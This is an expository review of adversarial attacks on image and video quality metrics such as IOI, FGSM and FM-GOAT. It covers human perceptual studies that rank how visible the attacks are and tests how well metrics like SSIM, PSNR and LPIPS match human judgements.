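IOI (Invisible One-Iteration) is the researchers' own attack. It starts with an FGSM step and then removes the changes that people would notice most easily. To do this, it uses a Fourier transform to split the frame into waves of different frequencies. It leaves the strongest 5% of the original's waves untouched, which carry the basic content of the scene, and applies the FGSM changes only to the rest, which carry texture and noise.

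IOI then gives each pixel a weight *w* between 0 and 1. It divides the standard deviation in a 3×3 window by the mean and rescales the results so that the highest in the frame is 1. It sets values below 0.01 to zero and takes the square root of the rest. The attacked frame is

$$I_a = I + w\,\big(H(I_p) - H(I)\big)$$

where *I* is the original frame, *I*ₚ the FGSM version and *H* the part made of the weaker waves. A pixel in a smooth sky gets a weight of zero or close to it, so it hardly changes. Shumitskaya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the change to any single pixel value, but a limit of this kind says little about what people see.

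FGSM also represents two other attacks in the comparison, SSAH and the attack by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Both limit visible damage by penalising the distance between the attacked image and the original. At the first step the two images are identical, so the distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The penalty then has no effect and the attack reduces to FGSM, so the raters never saw either attack working as intended.

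### Matching the attacks and collecting the votes

For each clip, the researchers first ran IOI at a fixed setting and recorded its relative gain. They then raised each rival attack's strength from zero in small steps until it reached the same gain. The search also stopped after five steps without improvement, so a rival could fall short of that gain.

IOI's gain averaged 14.6%, ranging from 7.9% on the clip "Ducks Take Off" to 23.9% on "Rush Hour". The matching aims to make the attacks equally effective within a clip, but their effect still varies widely between clips.

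The twelve source clips came from a public collection of test videos. Each had 75 frames of 1280×720 pixels, shown at 25 frames per second. The researchers compressed the clips with x264, which stored colour at half the resolution in each direction, partly blurring fine colour grain.

Raters picked the clip with better visual quality. The researchers excluded 200 raters and counted the votes of the other 685, who came from 31 countries and were aged 18 to 93. They report 8,220 responses, exactly 12 per rater, so the total appears to include the two verification pairs that each person judged. The reported cost of about $410 is consistent with this, since 8,220 pairs at $0.05 each come to $411. Excluding the verification pairs leaves 6,850 responses about the attacks.

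Small screens probably affected few of these votes. Of the 617 people with one of the eleven most common screen sizes, only 11 had a screen narrower than the clips.

### The scores beside four computed metrics

The table gives the Bradley–Terry scores with their 95% intervals, followed by the average of each full-reference metric. The numbers in brackets are ranks, where 1 is the version closest to the original by that metric.

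| Attack | Human score | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | VIF | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2.97 ± 0.16 | 0.941 (1) | 34.3 (2) | 0.669 (1) | 0.098 (1) |
| NVW | 2.16 ± 0.16 | 0.871 (3) | 33.4 (3) | 0.570 (3) | 0.178 (3) |
| Korhonen and You | 2.06 ± 0.16 | 0.855 (5) | 33.0 (5) | 0.550 (5) | 0.204 (5) |
| FGSM | 1.95 ± 0.16 | 0.859 (4) | 33.1 (4) | 0.555 (4) | 0.195 (4) |
| AdvJND | 1.76 ± 0.16 | 0.848 (6) | 34.5 (1) | 0.516 (6) | 0.153 (2) |
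| FACPA | 0.87 ± 0.17 | 0.887 (2) | 32.9 (6) | 0.578 (2) | 0.207 (6) |
| UAP | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.809 (7) | 29.8 (7) | 0.450 (7) | 0.301 (7) |

If the scores use the standard logistic scale, IOI would win about 69% of votes against NVW, 74% against FGSM and 94% against UAP. The intervals for IOI, FACPA and UAP don't overlap with those of any other attack. The order of the four attacks in between is much less certain. NVW has a clear lead over AdvJND, but the gap between FGSM and the attack by Korhonen and You corresponds to a split of only 53% to 47%. Shumitskaya and colleagues don't say how they calculated the intervals or handled "Can't choose" answers. If they treated all votes as independent, the true uncertainty is larger, because each person cast ten votes.

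UAP's score of 0.19 equals its margin of error, so its interval starts at exactly zero. The same is true of UAP on each of the twelve clips. The researchers therefore seem to have shifted the scores so that the lowest attack's interval starts at zero. IOI's score of 2.97 doesn't measure how clean it looks in absolute terms. Scores on different clips aren't directly comparable either, because the size of the shift varies.

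**Disagreements between metrics and raters.** AdvJND has the highest average PSNR, but raters ranked it fifth. It leads IOI by only 0.2 dB, and IOI's average has a margin of error of 1.7 dB, so the two are hardly distinguishable on PSNR. Raters clearly favored IOI, with scores that imply it would get about 77% of the votes against AdvJND. FACPA is second on both SSIM and VIF but sixth with raters, well below four attacks that score worse on those metrics.

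Some of the disagreement may come from motion. The researchers computed each metric frame by frame and averaged the results, so shuffling the frames of an attacked clip and its original in the same way would leave all four averages unchanged, although the clip would look terrible. The metrics therefore can't measure flicker, which Shumitskaya and colleagues mention as a visible fault in some of the rival clips. Flicker could explain part of FACPA's low rank, in which case its still frames might rank higher.

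**Rank correlations.** Spearman's rank correlation, which is negative when one order tends to reverse the other, comes from the differences in rank. With *d* as the difference between an attack's two ranks and *n* as the number of attacks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For SSIM, the differences in table order are 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 4 and 0. Their squares add up to 22, so ρ is 1 − 132/336, or about 0.61. Shumitskaya and colleagues don't report these correlations. The figures below come from applying the same calculation to their averages.

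| Metric | All seven attacks | Without IOI and UAP |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| PSNR | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| VIF | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| LPIPS | 0.75 | 0.30 |

With seven items, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the metrics reaches that. This is weak evidence against the metrics, since seven attacks are too few to detect moderate agreement. LPIPS would reach the threshold if FGSM and the attack by Korhonen and You swapped places in the human ranking. Their scores are close enough that another group of raters could easily have produced that order.

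The second column is more informative about the metrics. Every metric puts UAP last, and all except PSNR put IOI first, so most of the agreement comes from the two extremes. For the five attacks in between, SSIM and VIF don't help predict the human order. Five closely spaced scores aren't enough to judge a metric in general, but a researcher who had used SSIM to choose among these attacks would have picked FACPA, which raters liked least of the five.

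### Two clips with different results

IOI came first on eleven of the twelve clips and third on "Rush Hour". UAP came last on all twelve. NVW came second on six clips, the attack by Korhonen and You on three, FGSM on two and AdvJND on one.

The researchers report that raters separated the attacks best on "Blue Sky", which shows branches moving against a smooth sky, and least well on "Rush Hour", which has a noisy background.

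| Attack | "Blue Sky" score | "Blue Sky" PSNR (dB) | "Rush Hour" score | "Rush Hour" PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.05 ± 0.62 | 33.9 | 3.14 ± 0.49 | 38.5 |
| AdvJND | 2.20 ± 0.63 | 33.9 | 3.51 ± 0.49 | 44.1 |
| NVW | 1.91 ± 0.64 | 30.1 | 3.08 ± 0.49 | 40.4 |
| Korhonen and You | 1.56 ± 0.65 | 29.8 | 3.39 ± 0.49 | 40.4 |
| FGSM | 1.44 ± 0.66 | 30.8 | 3.04 ± 0.49 | 40.0 |
| FACPA | 1.11 ± 0.67 | 34.4 | 1.58 ± 0.59 | 36.0 |
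| UAP | 0.70 ± 0.70 | 31.6 | 0.71 ± 0.71 | 32.8 |

Raters had the clearest preferences on "Blue Sky". IOI and AdvJND have the same PSNR on this clip, but their scores imply that IOI would win about 86% of votes between them. FACPA has the highest PSNR but would lose to IOI about 95% of the time. The rank correlation with the human order is close to zero for SSIM, PSNR and VIF, and 0.36 for LPIPS.

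On "Rush Hour", AdvJND leads IOI by 0.37, which corresponds to winning about 59% of votes between the two. That lead is too small compared with the intervals to conclude that AdvJND looks better on this clip. The metrics' scores correlate much more strongly with the raters' here, at 0.82 to 0.89. All four metrics rank AdvJND first and FACPA and UAP last, as the raters did.

The noisy background probably helped to hide the attacks on "Rush Hour", but the perturbations there were also much smaller. FGSM had a PSNR of 40.0 dB on "Rush Hour" and 30.8 dB on "Blue Sky", so its mean squared error was about eight times lower on "Rush Hour". PaQ-2-PiQ was evidently easier to fool on that clip, since IOI reached its largest gain there with one of its smallest perturbations. The difference between the two clips therefore reflects both scenery and perturbation size. A cleaner test would use perturbations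 of equal size on both clips and let the gain vary.

Results on the other clips differ from the overall ranking. The attack by Korhonen and You is nearly level with FGSM in the pooled scores, but it leads by 1.70, or about 85% of votes, on the clip "Life" and trails by 0.46 on "Controlled Burn". Shumitskaya and colleagues observe that its edge filter selects only a small part of the picture. The attack may have to change that part heavily to reach the required gain, and on "Controlled Burn" its PSNR is 1.9 dB lower than FGSM's. On "Crowd Run", FGSM came second, so concentrating changes in textured areas had no measurable benefit for the rival attacks that did so.

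Few of the leads are secure when based on one clip's votes. IOI's interval is entirely above the runner-up's only on "Blue Sky" and "Red Kayak". Its first place on so many different clips is stronger evidence than its lead on any one clip.

### Limits of the ranking

The researchers made the attacks stronger on the clips than on still images so that raters could tell them apart. The average gain was 15.3% on the clips, against 7.7% in their main tests on stills. This was sensible for a ranking, and the votes support the claim that IOI looks cleaner than its six rivals. But the trials can't show whether IOI is invisible, as its name implies, because the attacks were stronger than in the main tests and the researchers report no score for the unaltered clips. That score would have shown how often people prefer the original to IOI. Adding the originals as an eighth competitor would have been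 easy, since the researchers had compressed them in the same way as the attacked clips.

Errors in matching the attacks' gains may have put the two lowest-ranked attacks at a disadvantage. On still images with the same target metric, IOI averaged a gain of 7.3%, while UAP reached 11.6% and FACPA 9.7%. Stronger attacks are usually easier to see, so a similar mismatch on the clips would have made these two look worse than they should. The paper doesn't report the rivals' gains on the clips. If its overall average of 15.3% gives equal weight to the seven sets of clips, the six rivals averaged about 15.4%, close to IOI's 14.6%, but one of them could still have exceeded the target gain considerably. The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of UAP's deficit, which was large on every clip, but it makes the size of the gap hard to trust.

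The search also doesn't guarantee equal gain. When Shumitskaya and colleagues attacked another metric, Hyper-IQA, on still images, FGSM averaged a gain of only 1.0%, while IOI averaged 7.9%. No raters judged those images. A paper that uses this procedure should report the gain each attack reached.

Limiting the attacks to a single step favours IOI, which the researchers designed for that setting. They also ran six attacks for 20 steps on still images, matched at a gain of 13%. Four of them, including IOI, had nearly the same SSIM, from 0.970 to 0.978, and IOI had the lowest PSNR of the six. The researchers conclude that most of the methods are almost equivalent at 20 steps. That conclusion rests on computed metrics, and the clip results give good reason to doubt that close metric scores mean a similar appearance. New votes would be needed to find out whether IOI keeps any of its lead at 20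 steps.

A practical argument supports the restriction. For the same computing time, an attacker can change every frame with one step or every tenth frame with ten. On "Controlled Burn", changing every frame once gave the highest average gain, and the gain fell steadily as the researchers concentrated the steps on fewer frames. An attacker who needs to process video quickly would therefore choose one step. But the time a step takes varies between attacks. IOI processed about eight frames per second, while AdvJND needed about 100 seconds per frame, so it could not have been used for live video.

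The researchers compared their own attack, IOI, with other people's, and set the strength of every rival by reference to IOI. Raters could not tell whose attack was whose, so the votes are hard to bias. The design could still favour IOI through the choice of one step, the level of gain or the target. In the researchers' still-image tests at three levels of gain, IOI had the best SSIM, VIF and LPIPS each time, which suggests that the chosen level was not decisive. The target may matter more. In the still-image tests, AdvJND was among the worst attacks on PaQ-2-PiQ, with an SSIM of 0.740. Against a third metric, TReS, it reached 0.915 at nearly the same gain as IOI, second only to IOI's 0.945. Its fifth place with raters may therefore be specific to PaQ-2-PiQ. The researchers have published the code and the attacked clips, so another group could repeat the trials with unaltered clips included.

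### A second ranking, on still images

A smaller Bradley–Terry ranking from 2025 also used human raters. It compared five attacks on still images, all against TOPIQ, another no-reference metric. The experimenters again included an attack of their own, FM-GOAT, and the two research teams share a member, so the second ranking is not a fully independent check on the first.

FM-GOAT is designed to raise the metric's score without increasing the measured distance from the original. At each step it calculates the direction that would raise the score fastest, and the directions in which the L2 distance, SSIM and LPIPS would change fastest. It then subtracts from the first direction any part that lies along the other three. A small enough step in the remaining direction should raise the score while leaving the three distance measures almost unchanged. A mask then concentrates the change on edges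 and texture.

More than 350 people gave over 5,900 responses to 525 pairs of images made from 35 photographs. They saw one image at a time, pressed a button to switch between the two, and picked the less distorted one. At least ten people rated each pair, and each person answered three verification questions. There were fifteen pairs per photograph, which is the number for six versions rather than five, so the sixth version was probably the unaltered original. However, the published ranking only compares the attacks with each other.

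FM-GOAT came first, with the attack by Korhonen and You close behind. The other three scored much lower: the attack by Zhang and colleagues, a multi-step version of FGSM, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. StAdv came last, probably because it makes the edges of objects look jagged.

The attack by Korhonen and You ranked high here, unlike in the video study, where raters found it about as visible as FGSM. It had five steps this time instead of one, which fits the argument that a one-step limit penalises such attacks. The target, the images and the viewing method also changed, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference. The experimenters also matched the attacks less closely, choosing settings with roughly similar effects on the metrics.

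The same project shows that computed metrics can be misleading when used to compare attacks. On a separate set of 1,000 images, the experimenters matched FM-GOAT's gain on TOPIQ to that of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, image by image. FM-GOAT's version was then closer to the original in only 6.8% of cases by the learned metric DISTS, but in 98.5% by SSIM. The human votes, on a smaller set of photographs, agreed with SSIM. The attack by Zhang and colleagues used DISTS to limit its own damage, so its good DISTS score mainly reflects that optimisation. FM-GOAT has the same advantage on SSIM and LPIPS. Neither attack had optimised PieAPP, another learned metric, by which FM-GOAT's version was closer to the original in 77.7% of cases, in line with the human votes.

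Other recent human studies of attacks used different designs. Fazlija and colleagues ranked six attacks that may change colours or regenerate parts of the image, using ratings of single images. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 60 observers rate images from twelve attacks against the clean originals. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) applies Thurstone's model to human judgements, but to score three noise budgets rather than different attacks.

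## What other human studies show about metrics and perception

The two Bradley–Terry rankings cover seven and five attacks, too few to judge a metric. Other studies have tested whether computed distances match what people see, using judgements on hundreds or thousands of attacked images. Participants in those studies did not choose between two attacked versions of the same picture.

### Early tests of pixel norms

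In 2018, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues asked people what thumbnails altered by adversarial attacks depicted. People sometimes gave different answers for two thumbnails at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. Sen, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* that people may notice a change in a normal-sized photograph well before it is large enough to alter what the photograph seems to show.

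In their 2019 experiment, Sen and colleagues directly measured when people notice a perturbation. Each participant started from an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different. Two of the ten perturbations came from attacks on the image classifier Inception V3, one using FGSM and the other using PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. The other eight were artificial patterns that changed a single colour value, 288 values, a large square or the whole image. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

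The artificial patterns test all Lp norms at once. Each pattern changes all its values by the same amount, so if any of these norms matched perception, two patterns with the same number of changed values would become noticeable at the same strength. On the cat image, 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, but 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at 37. On the panda image, 288 scattered red values became noticeable at 57.5 levels, but changes to all three channels of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, became noticeable at 31.

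Changing more of the picture could make the change harder to see. In the panda image, people noticed a change to a central square of 101×101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

A perfect measure would give the same distance for every just-noticeable version of a photograph. In their later paper, Sen and colleagues quantify the departure from this with a ratio:

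$$\kappa = \frac{\max_v d(x_v, x_0)}{\min_v d(x_v, x_0)}$$

Here *x*₀ is the photograph, *x*ᵥ is the version with perturbation *v* at the strength at which people noticed it, and *d* is the measure under test. A perfect measure has a κ of 1. The values below are based on the median strength and exclude people who never noticed a change.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
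| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| L2 distance between Inception V3 responses | 512 | 683 | 381 |

No measure comes close to 1. A second estimate, based on the strength at which a quarter of participants had noticed, was lowest for L3 on the macaw, at 5.7. L3 also fit best in the 2019 paper, which used a different criterion.

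The largest ratios probably exaggerate the problem for real attacks. Two of the patterns changed a single colour value, which barely affects L1 or SSIM, so the smallest distance in the ratio is tiny. The mismatch is milder between patterns that change more values. For the panda image, a just-noticeable change to 96 scattered pixels and a just-noticeable change to the whole image differ by a factor of about 9 in L2 and 3 in L3.

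The mismatch still matters for choosing a budget. Many papers allow an L∞ change of 8 levels. In the cat image, people didn't notice a small central rectangle until it had changed by 35 levels, while Inception V3 began to classify the cat as a lynx at 20. An attack between those strengths would change the model's classification without people noticing, even though it exceeds the budget. In the panda image, people noticed FGSM at 4 levels, well within the budget.

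Recent attacks also differ in visibility at equal budgets. In the comparison at ε = 16 from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people picked images from AnyAttack most often, followed by those from SSA-CWA.

### Graded damage from six attacks

In 2019, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* tested a wider set of metrics against human ratings of 360 attacked images, made by applying six attacks at five strengths to twelve photographs. In a laboratory, 18 people rated the impairment in each attacked image from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with three pixel norms and fifteen full-reference metrics, which did not include LPIPS.

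The metric MAD (most apparent distortion) had the highest rank correlation with the grades, at 0.973. L2 and PSNR tied for second at 0.958, followed by SSIM at 0.939 and VIF at 0.932. L∞ came last at 0.645.

The researchers conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible attacks are. Their results support this for L∞, but hardly for L2, since only MAD had a higher rank correlation. PSNR and L2 carry the same information here because all the images were 299×299 pixels. L2's lower linear correlation (0.914, against 0.962 for PSNR) can therefore only come from how well the curve that the researchers fitted before calculating the correlation suits each measure's units.

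The high correlations are also partly due to the wide range of attack strengths. The FGSM budgets ran from about half a level to 102 levels, and the images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged. Almost any measure that rises with attack strength will put such images in roughly the right order, which is easier than ranking attacks of similar visibility.

### Attacked faces shown alone

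In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested four attacks that could help people keep face-recognition systems from identifying them in photographs. All four were black-box attacks, which query the model and use its outputs without access to its internals. An attack succeeded if the model no longer matched the altered face to another photograph of the same person.

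Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one face at a time, not a pair, and said whether it had been digitally altered, with "can't tell" as a third option. Before starting, they saw an unaltered face and a heavily attacked one as examples. For each attack and budget, the researchers used 100 images, some of them unaltered. Eleven people judged each image, and accuracy is the share of images for which the majority answer was right. The table shows the results at a budget of 20, along with DSSIM, which rises as SSIM falls.

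| Attack | Success rate | Human accuracy | Average L2 | Average DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 99.8% | 54% | 6.75 | 0.033 |
| SimBA | 97.8% | 59% | 4.78 | 0.016 |
| NES | 99.8% | 60% | 5.92 | 0.025 |
| Square | 99.8% | 97% | 14.97 | 0.059 |

Square uses its full budget on every image, while some of the other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. This helps explain why its perturbations are so much larger at the same budget, and people spotted them almost every time. Square is also the most visible attack by both metrics. Bandits is more visible than SimBA and NES by these metrics, although workers were least accurate on Bandits. But a percentage based on 100 images has a standard error of about five points, so the gap between 54% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

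Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues publish averages for 24 combinations of attack and budget. Calculated from these averages, the linear correlation with human accuracy is 0.89 for L2 and 0.85 for DSSIM, so their conclusion that neither metric correlates linearly with what people notice is too strong. Without the Square attack, the L2 correlation falls to 0.72. The metrics separate Square, which is obviously visible, from the other attacks, but are less reliable for the rest.

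Accuracy is also an awkward measure of visibility here. It combines attacked and unaltered faces, so it doesn't show how often people flagged an unaltered face. The researchers treat 50% as the result of guessing, but a majority vote of "can't tell" never counts as correct, so people who see no difference can score below 50%. Accuracy for the Bandits attack was 42% at its smallest budget.

### The disagreement over LPIPS

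In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues reported a much better result for a computed metric. Participants saw an original and its attacked version for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, people called them different only 4.1% of the time, so guessing accounted for few of the "different" answers.

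The seven attacks were more varied than those in the 2019 rating study. Two limited the L2 or L∞ norm of the perturbation, one changed the image's JPEG encoding, one shifted pixels slightly (StAdv) and one altered colours (ReColorAdv). The researchers' own two attacks limited LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. Each attack had three strengths.

For each attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. They used LPIPS without the weights its designers had fitted to human votes. The best version used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and reached a linear correlation of 0.94. Even LPIPS based on an untrained network correlated better with the answers than L2 did.

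This appears to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found that distances between a network's internal responses fit human judgement worse than L2. But they measured those distances only in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that FGSM and PGD had attacked, and didn't test LPIPS. An attack that changes a network's output usually has to change the responses that produce it, so this distance can be large even when the picture looks almost the same. On the macaw, the just-noticeable version of PGD had a median distance of 13.6 in that layer, compared with 1.8 for 288 scattered red values. LPIPS combines several layers, here from AlexNet, which was not the classifier attacked.

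Sen and colleagues tested whether a measure gave the same distance to images that were all just noticeable, while Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS rose as visibility increased. A metric can rise with visibility on average and still give very different values to images that are all just noticeable.

**Averaging.** With seven attacks at three strengths, the correlation of 0.94 rests on at most 21 averages. Averaging over many images removes most of the differences between pictures, including how well each one masks a change. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the variance, in both LPIPS and visibility, lies between these 21 groups, and that the two are unrelated within a group. The correlation over single images is then

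$$r_{\text{images}} = b \cdot r_{\text{groups}}$$

If *b* is one half, a correlation of 0.94 for the averages corresponds to 0.47 for single images. The true single-image correlation is probably higher, because LPIPS should detect some differences within a group.

Averaging makes sense, however, because the study had only about five answers per pair, which give a rough estimate of the share of people who would see a difference in that pair. If the true share varied evenly from 0 to 100% across pairs, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the answers for single pairs. A low correlation across single pairs would therefore partly reflect noise in the answers.

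**Range of strengths.** Correlations also fall when the attacks are similar in strength. If the values of the metric spread only *k* times as widely as in the full set, and the errors stay the same size, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.94 falls to 0.57 when the spread shrinks to a quarter of the original. Shumitskaya and colleagues matched their video attacks by relative gain, which narrows the range. The rank correlation of 0.75 for LPIPS in their data therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result.

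Shifting an edge by a fraction of a pixel or recolouring a wall changes many pixel values considerably, so the L2 distance can be large even when the change is hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 and L∞ distances varied widely between kinds of attack, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks of similar visibility. All six attacks in the 2019 rating study used the classifier's gradients to change pixel values directly, which may be why L2 did so well there. LPIPS seems most useful for comparing different kinds of change.

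The evidence therefore supports using LPIPS to estimate the average visibility of varied attacks across a wide range of strengths. There is much less support for using it to judge a single image or compare two closely matched attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their images and answers, so other researchers could partly settle the question by calculating the correlation within each attack.

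### A metric trained on attacks

Liu and colleagues collected a much larger set of ratings and used it to train a new metric. They made 10,586 attacked images by applying twelve attacks to 400 photographs, keeping only images that fooled Inception V3. Four groups of 15 people each rated a quarter of the photographs in a laboratory.

The usual impairment scale gives the same grade to all images whose impairments people can't see. To separate these images, Liu and colleagues had observers rate images in two steps. Observers first looked at the original and the attacked image side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they gave a score below 80 according to how annoying it was. Otherwise they opened a greyscale map of the differences and increased its contrast. The image scored 80 if the differences showed when amplified five times, 95 if they showed only at twenty times, and 100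 if they never showed, though no image averaged 100.

The table compares the rank correlations from this study with those from 2019.

| Metric | Six attacks (2019) | Twelve attacks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| VIF | 0.932 | 0.808 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.657 |

L0's performance fell the most. The newer set includes attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which are easy to see but have a low L0. Most other metrics also did worse with the more varied attacks. In one example, observers gave an FGSM image with a PSNR of 28.35 dB a score of 33 out of 100. They gave an image from an attack that shifts pixels a score of 58, despite its lower PSNR of 27.36 dB.

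PSNR and L2 may still look better than they should. Scores of 80 and above depend on the size of pixel differences in an amplified map that people would never see in normal viewing, which gives pixel-based measures an advantage in predicting them. Liu and colleagues also tested the metrics on only the images scoring below 80. The metrics performed poorly there too, although the narrower range would lower the correlations anyway.

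They discarded as outliers any scores outside the 95% confidence interval of an image's average. With 15 observers, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation to either side of the average, so the rule removes roughly 60% of the scores if they follow a bell curve. This may hardly change the average, but it removes much of the disagreement between observers from the data.

Liu and colleagues' metric, A2SM, extracts features from the original and attacked images with two networks, one suited to local detail and the other to the whole picture. It scores each patch of the image and combines the scores into a weighted average, accounting for how strongly the attack changed each patch and how important the patch is in the original. On photographs not used in training, A2SM had a rank correlation of 0.978 with the human scores.

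Most of that success seems to come from the training data rather than the design. AHIQ, an existing learned metric, had a correlation of 0.457 using its published weights and 0.972 after training on the new ratings. When Liu and colleagues trained A2SM on TID2013, a collection of images with ordinary distortions such as noise and blur, its correlation was only 0.875, slightly below PSNR's.

The main test used new photographs but the same twelve attacks, so it doesn't show how A2SM would score a new kind of attack. Leaving one attack out of training and then testing on it would be more informative, because a researcher who invents an attack needs a metric that works on attacks nobody has rated yet.

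### Attacks that change colours or content

All the metrics in the 2019 and 2025 comparisons measure distance from the original image. This makes less sense for unrestricted attacks, whose images only need to look real. In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks with 346 raters. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. None of the six met the researchers' standard for imperceptibility.

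Fazlija and colleagues also combined several objective metrics into one aggregate score, which ranked the six attacks in almost the reverse of the human order. TOPIQ, the no-reference metric used as the target in the second Bradley–Terry ranking, came closer to the human order.

TOPIQ scores each image without its original, as the raters did, which may be why its ranking was closer to the human ranking. But with only six attacks, a few swaps in the ranking would change the result considerably, and TOPIQ may not do as well on other attacks.

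### AI models as raters

Human trials cost money and take time, so a model that could replace the raters would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It consistently detected attacked images from four of the six attacks, and they suggest using it as a preliminary test. A developer could use it to find visible faults early, but people might still notice an attack that passes the test, since they could distinguish images from all six attacks from real photographs.

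GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. A higher detection rate alone wouldn't make a model a good substitute for human judges, because the model might detect statistical traces that people cannot see and so label an invisible attack as visible. A useful test would compare the model's answers with human answers image by image and include clean images to measure false alarms. It would also report results for each attack separately, because a good average can hide failure on one of them.

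A rating model may also be vulnerable to attack. When Liu and colleagues used FGSM against A2SM, its scores rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker could have had access to a model, people therefore need to confirm its high scores.

### Visible difference, quality and realism

The studies asked people different questions, so their correlations aren't directly comparable. The table groups the studies by what people judged. "Realism" covers trials in which people saw the image without its original and judged whether it looked altered.

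| Judgement | Study | What people did | Result for the metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible difference | Sen and colleagues | 42 people strengthened changes to three photographs until they noticed them | No measure was constant at the threshold; L3 came closest |
| Visible difference | Laidlaw and colleagues | Online workers judged 2,800 pairs as same or different | LPIPS with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with averaged answers |
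| Visible difference, then annoyance or an amplified difference map | Liu and colleagues | 60 people rated 10,586 images beside their originals | Rank correlation of 0.885 for PSNR and 0.978 for A2SM |
| Quality compared with the original | *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* | 18 people graded damage in 360 images | Rank correlation of 0.973 for MAD, 0.958 for L2 and 0.645 for L∞ |
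| Quality of two attacked versions | Shumitskaya and colleagues | 685 people chose the better of two clips | Rank correlation of 0.75 for LPIPS over seven attacks |
| Realism | Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Online workers said whether single faces looked altered | Correlation of 0.89 for L2 with averaged accuracy |
| Realism | *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Ten people picked the 20 most perturbed of 40 images | Attacks with the same L∞ budget ranged from about 30% to 84% |
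| Realism | Fazlija and colleagues | 346 people rated single images from six attacks | An aggregate of metrics nearly reversed the human order; TOPIQ came closer |

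## Why equal measured distortion can look different

Two attacked images can have the same measured distortion and look different because the formula leaves out something that affects visibility, such as whether the noise falls on sky or on gravel. An attack that uses a metric to limit its distortion can also reduce the distortion measured by that metric without becoming less visible. Vision researchers have measured most of the effects that formulas leave out, but mainly with striped patterns on simple backgrounds. Papers on attacks often use example pictures to argue that these effects explain how attacks look, which is much weaker evidence than measurements.

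### Metrics tested on laboratory patterns

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 full-reference metrics the way vision researchers test people. Each metric compares a background with and without a faint striped patch, at many levels of contrast. The alignment score is the correlation between the metric's output and the patch's contrast, with contrast measured in multiples of the lowest level people can detect. A perfect score is 1. For colour, they measured how unequally a metric responds to patterns that people see as equally strong, so lower is better.

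| Metric | Patch on a plain background | Patch over stripes | Patch over noise | Colour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | – |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | – |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | – |
| VIF | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.38 | – |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

MS-SSIM applies SSIM at several image sizes. ColorVideoVDP is an explicit model of human vision based on the same sensitivity data as the human thresholds in the first column, so its 0.89 is unsurprising.

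These scores measure what a metric responds to, but not how well it predicts ratings of real pictures. MAD scored only 0.13 on plain backgrounds, yet it was the metric that agreed best with human grades in the 2019 rating study.

### Texture and smooth areas

A pattern needs more contrast to be visible when the background already has strong contrast. Laboratory experiments have firmly established this effect, called visual masking. PSNR and the Lp norms can't reflect it because they use only the difference between the original and altered images.

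SSIM does allow for masking to some extent. Suppose an attack adds noise of variance *v* to a window whose own variance is σ², without changing its average brightness. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = 1 - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2 + v + C_2}$$

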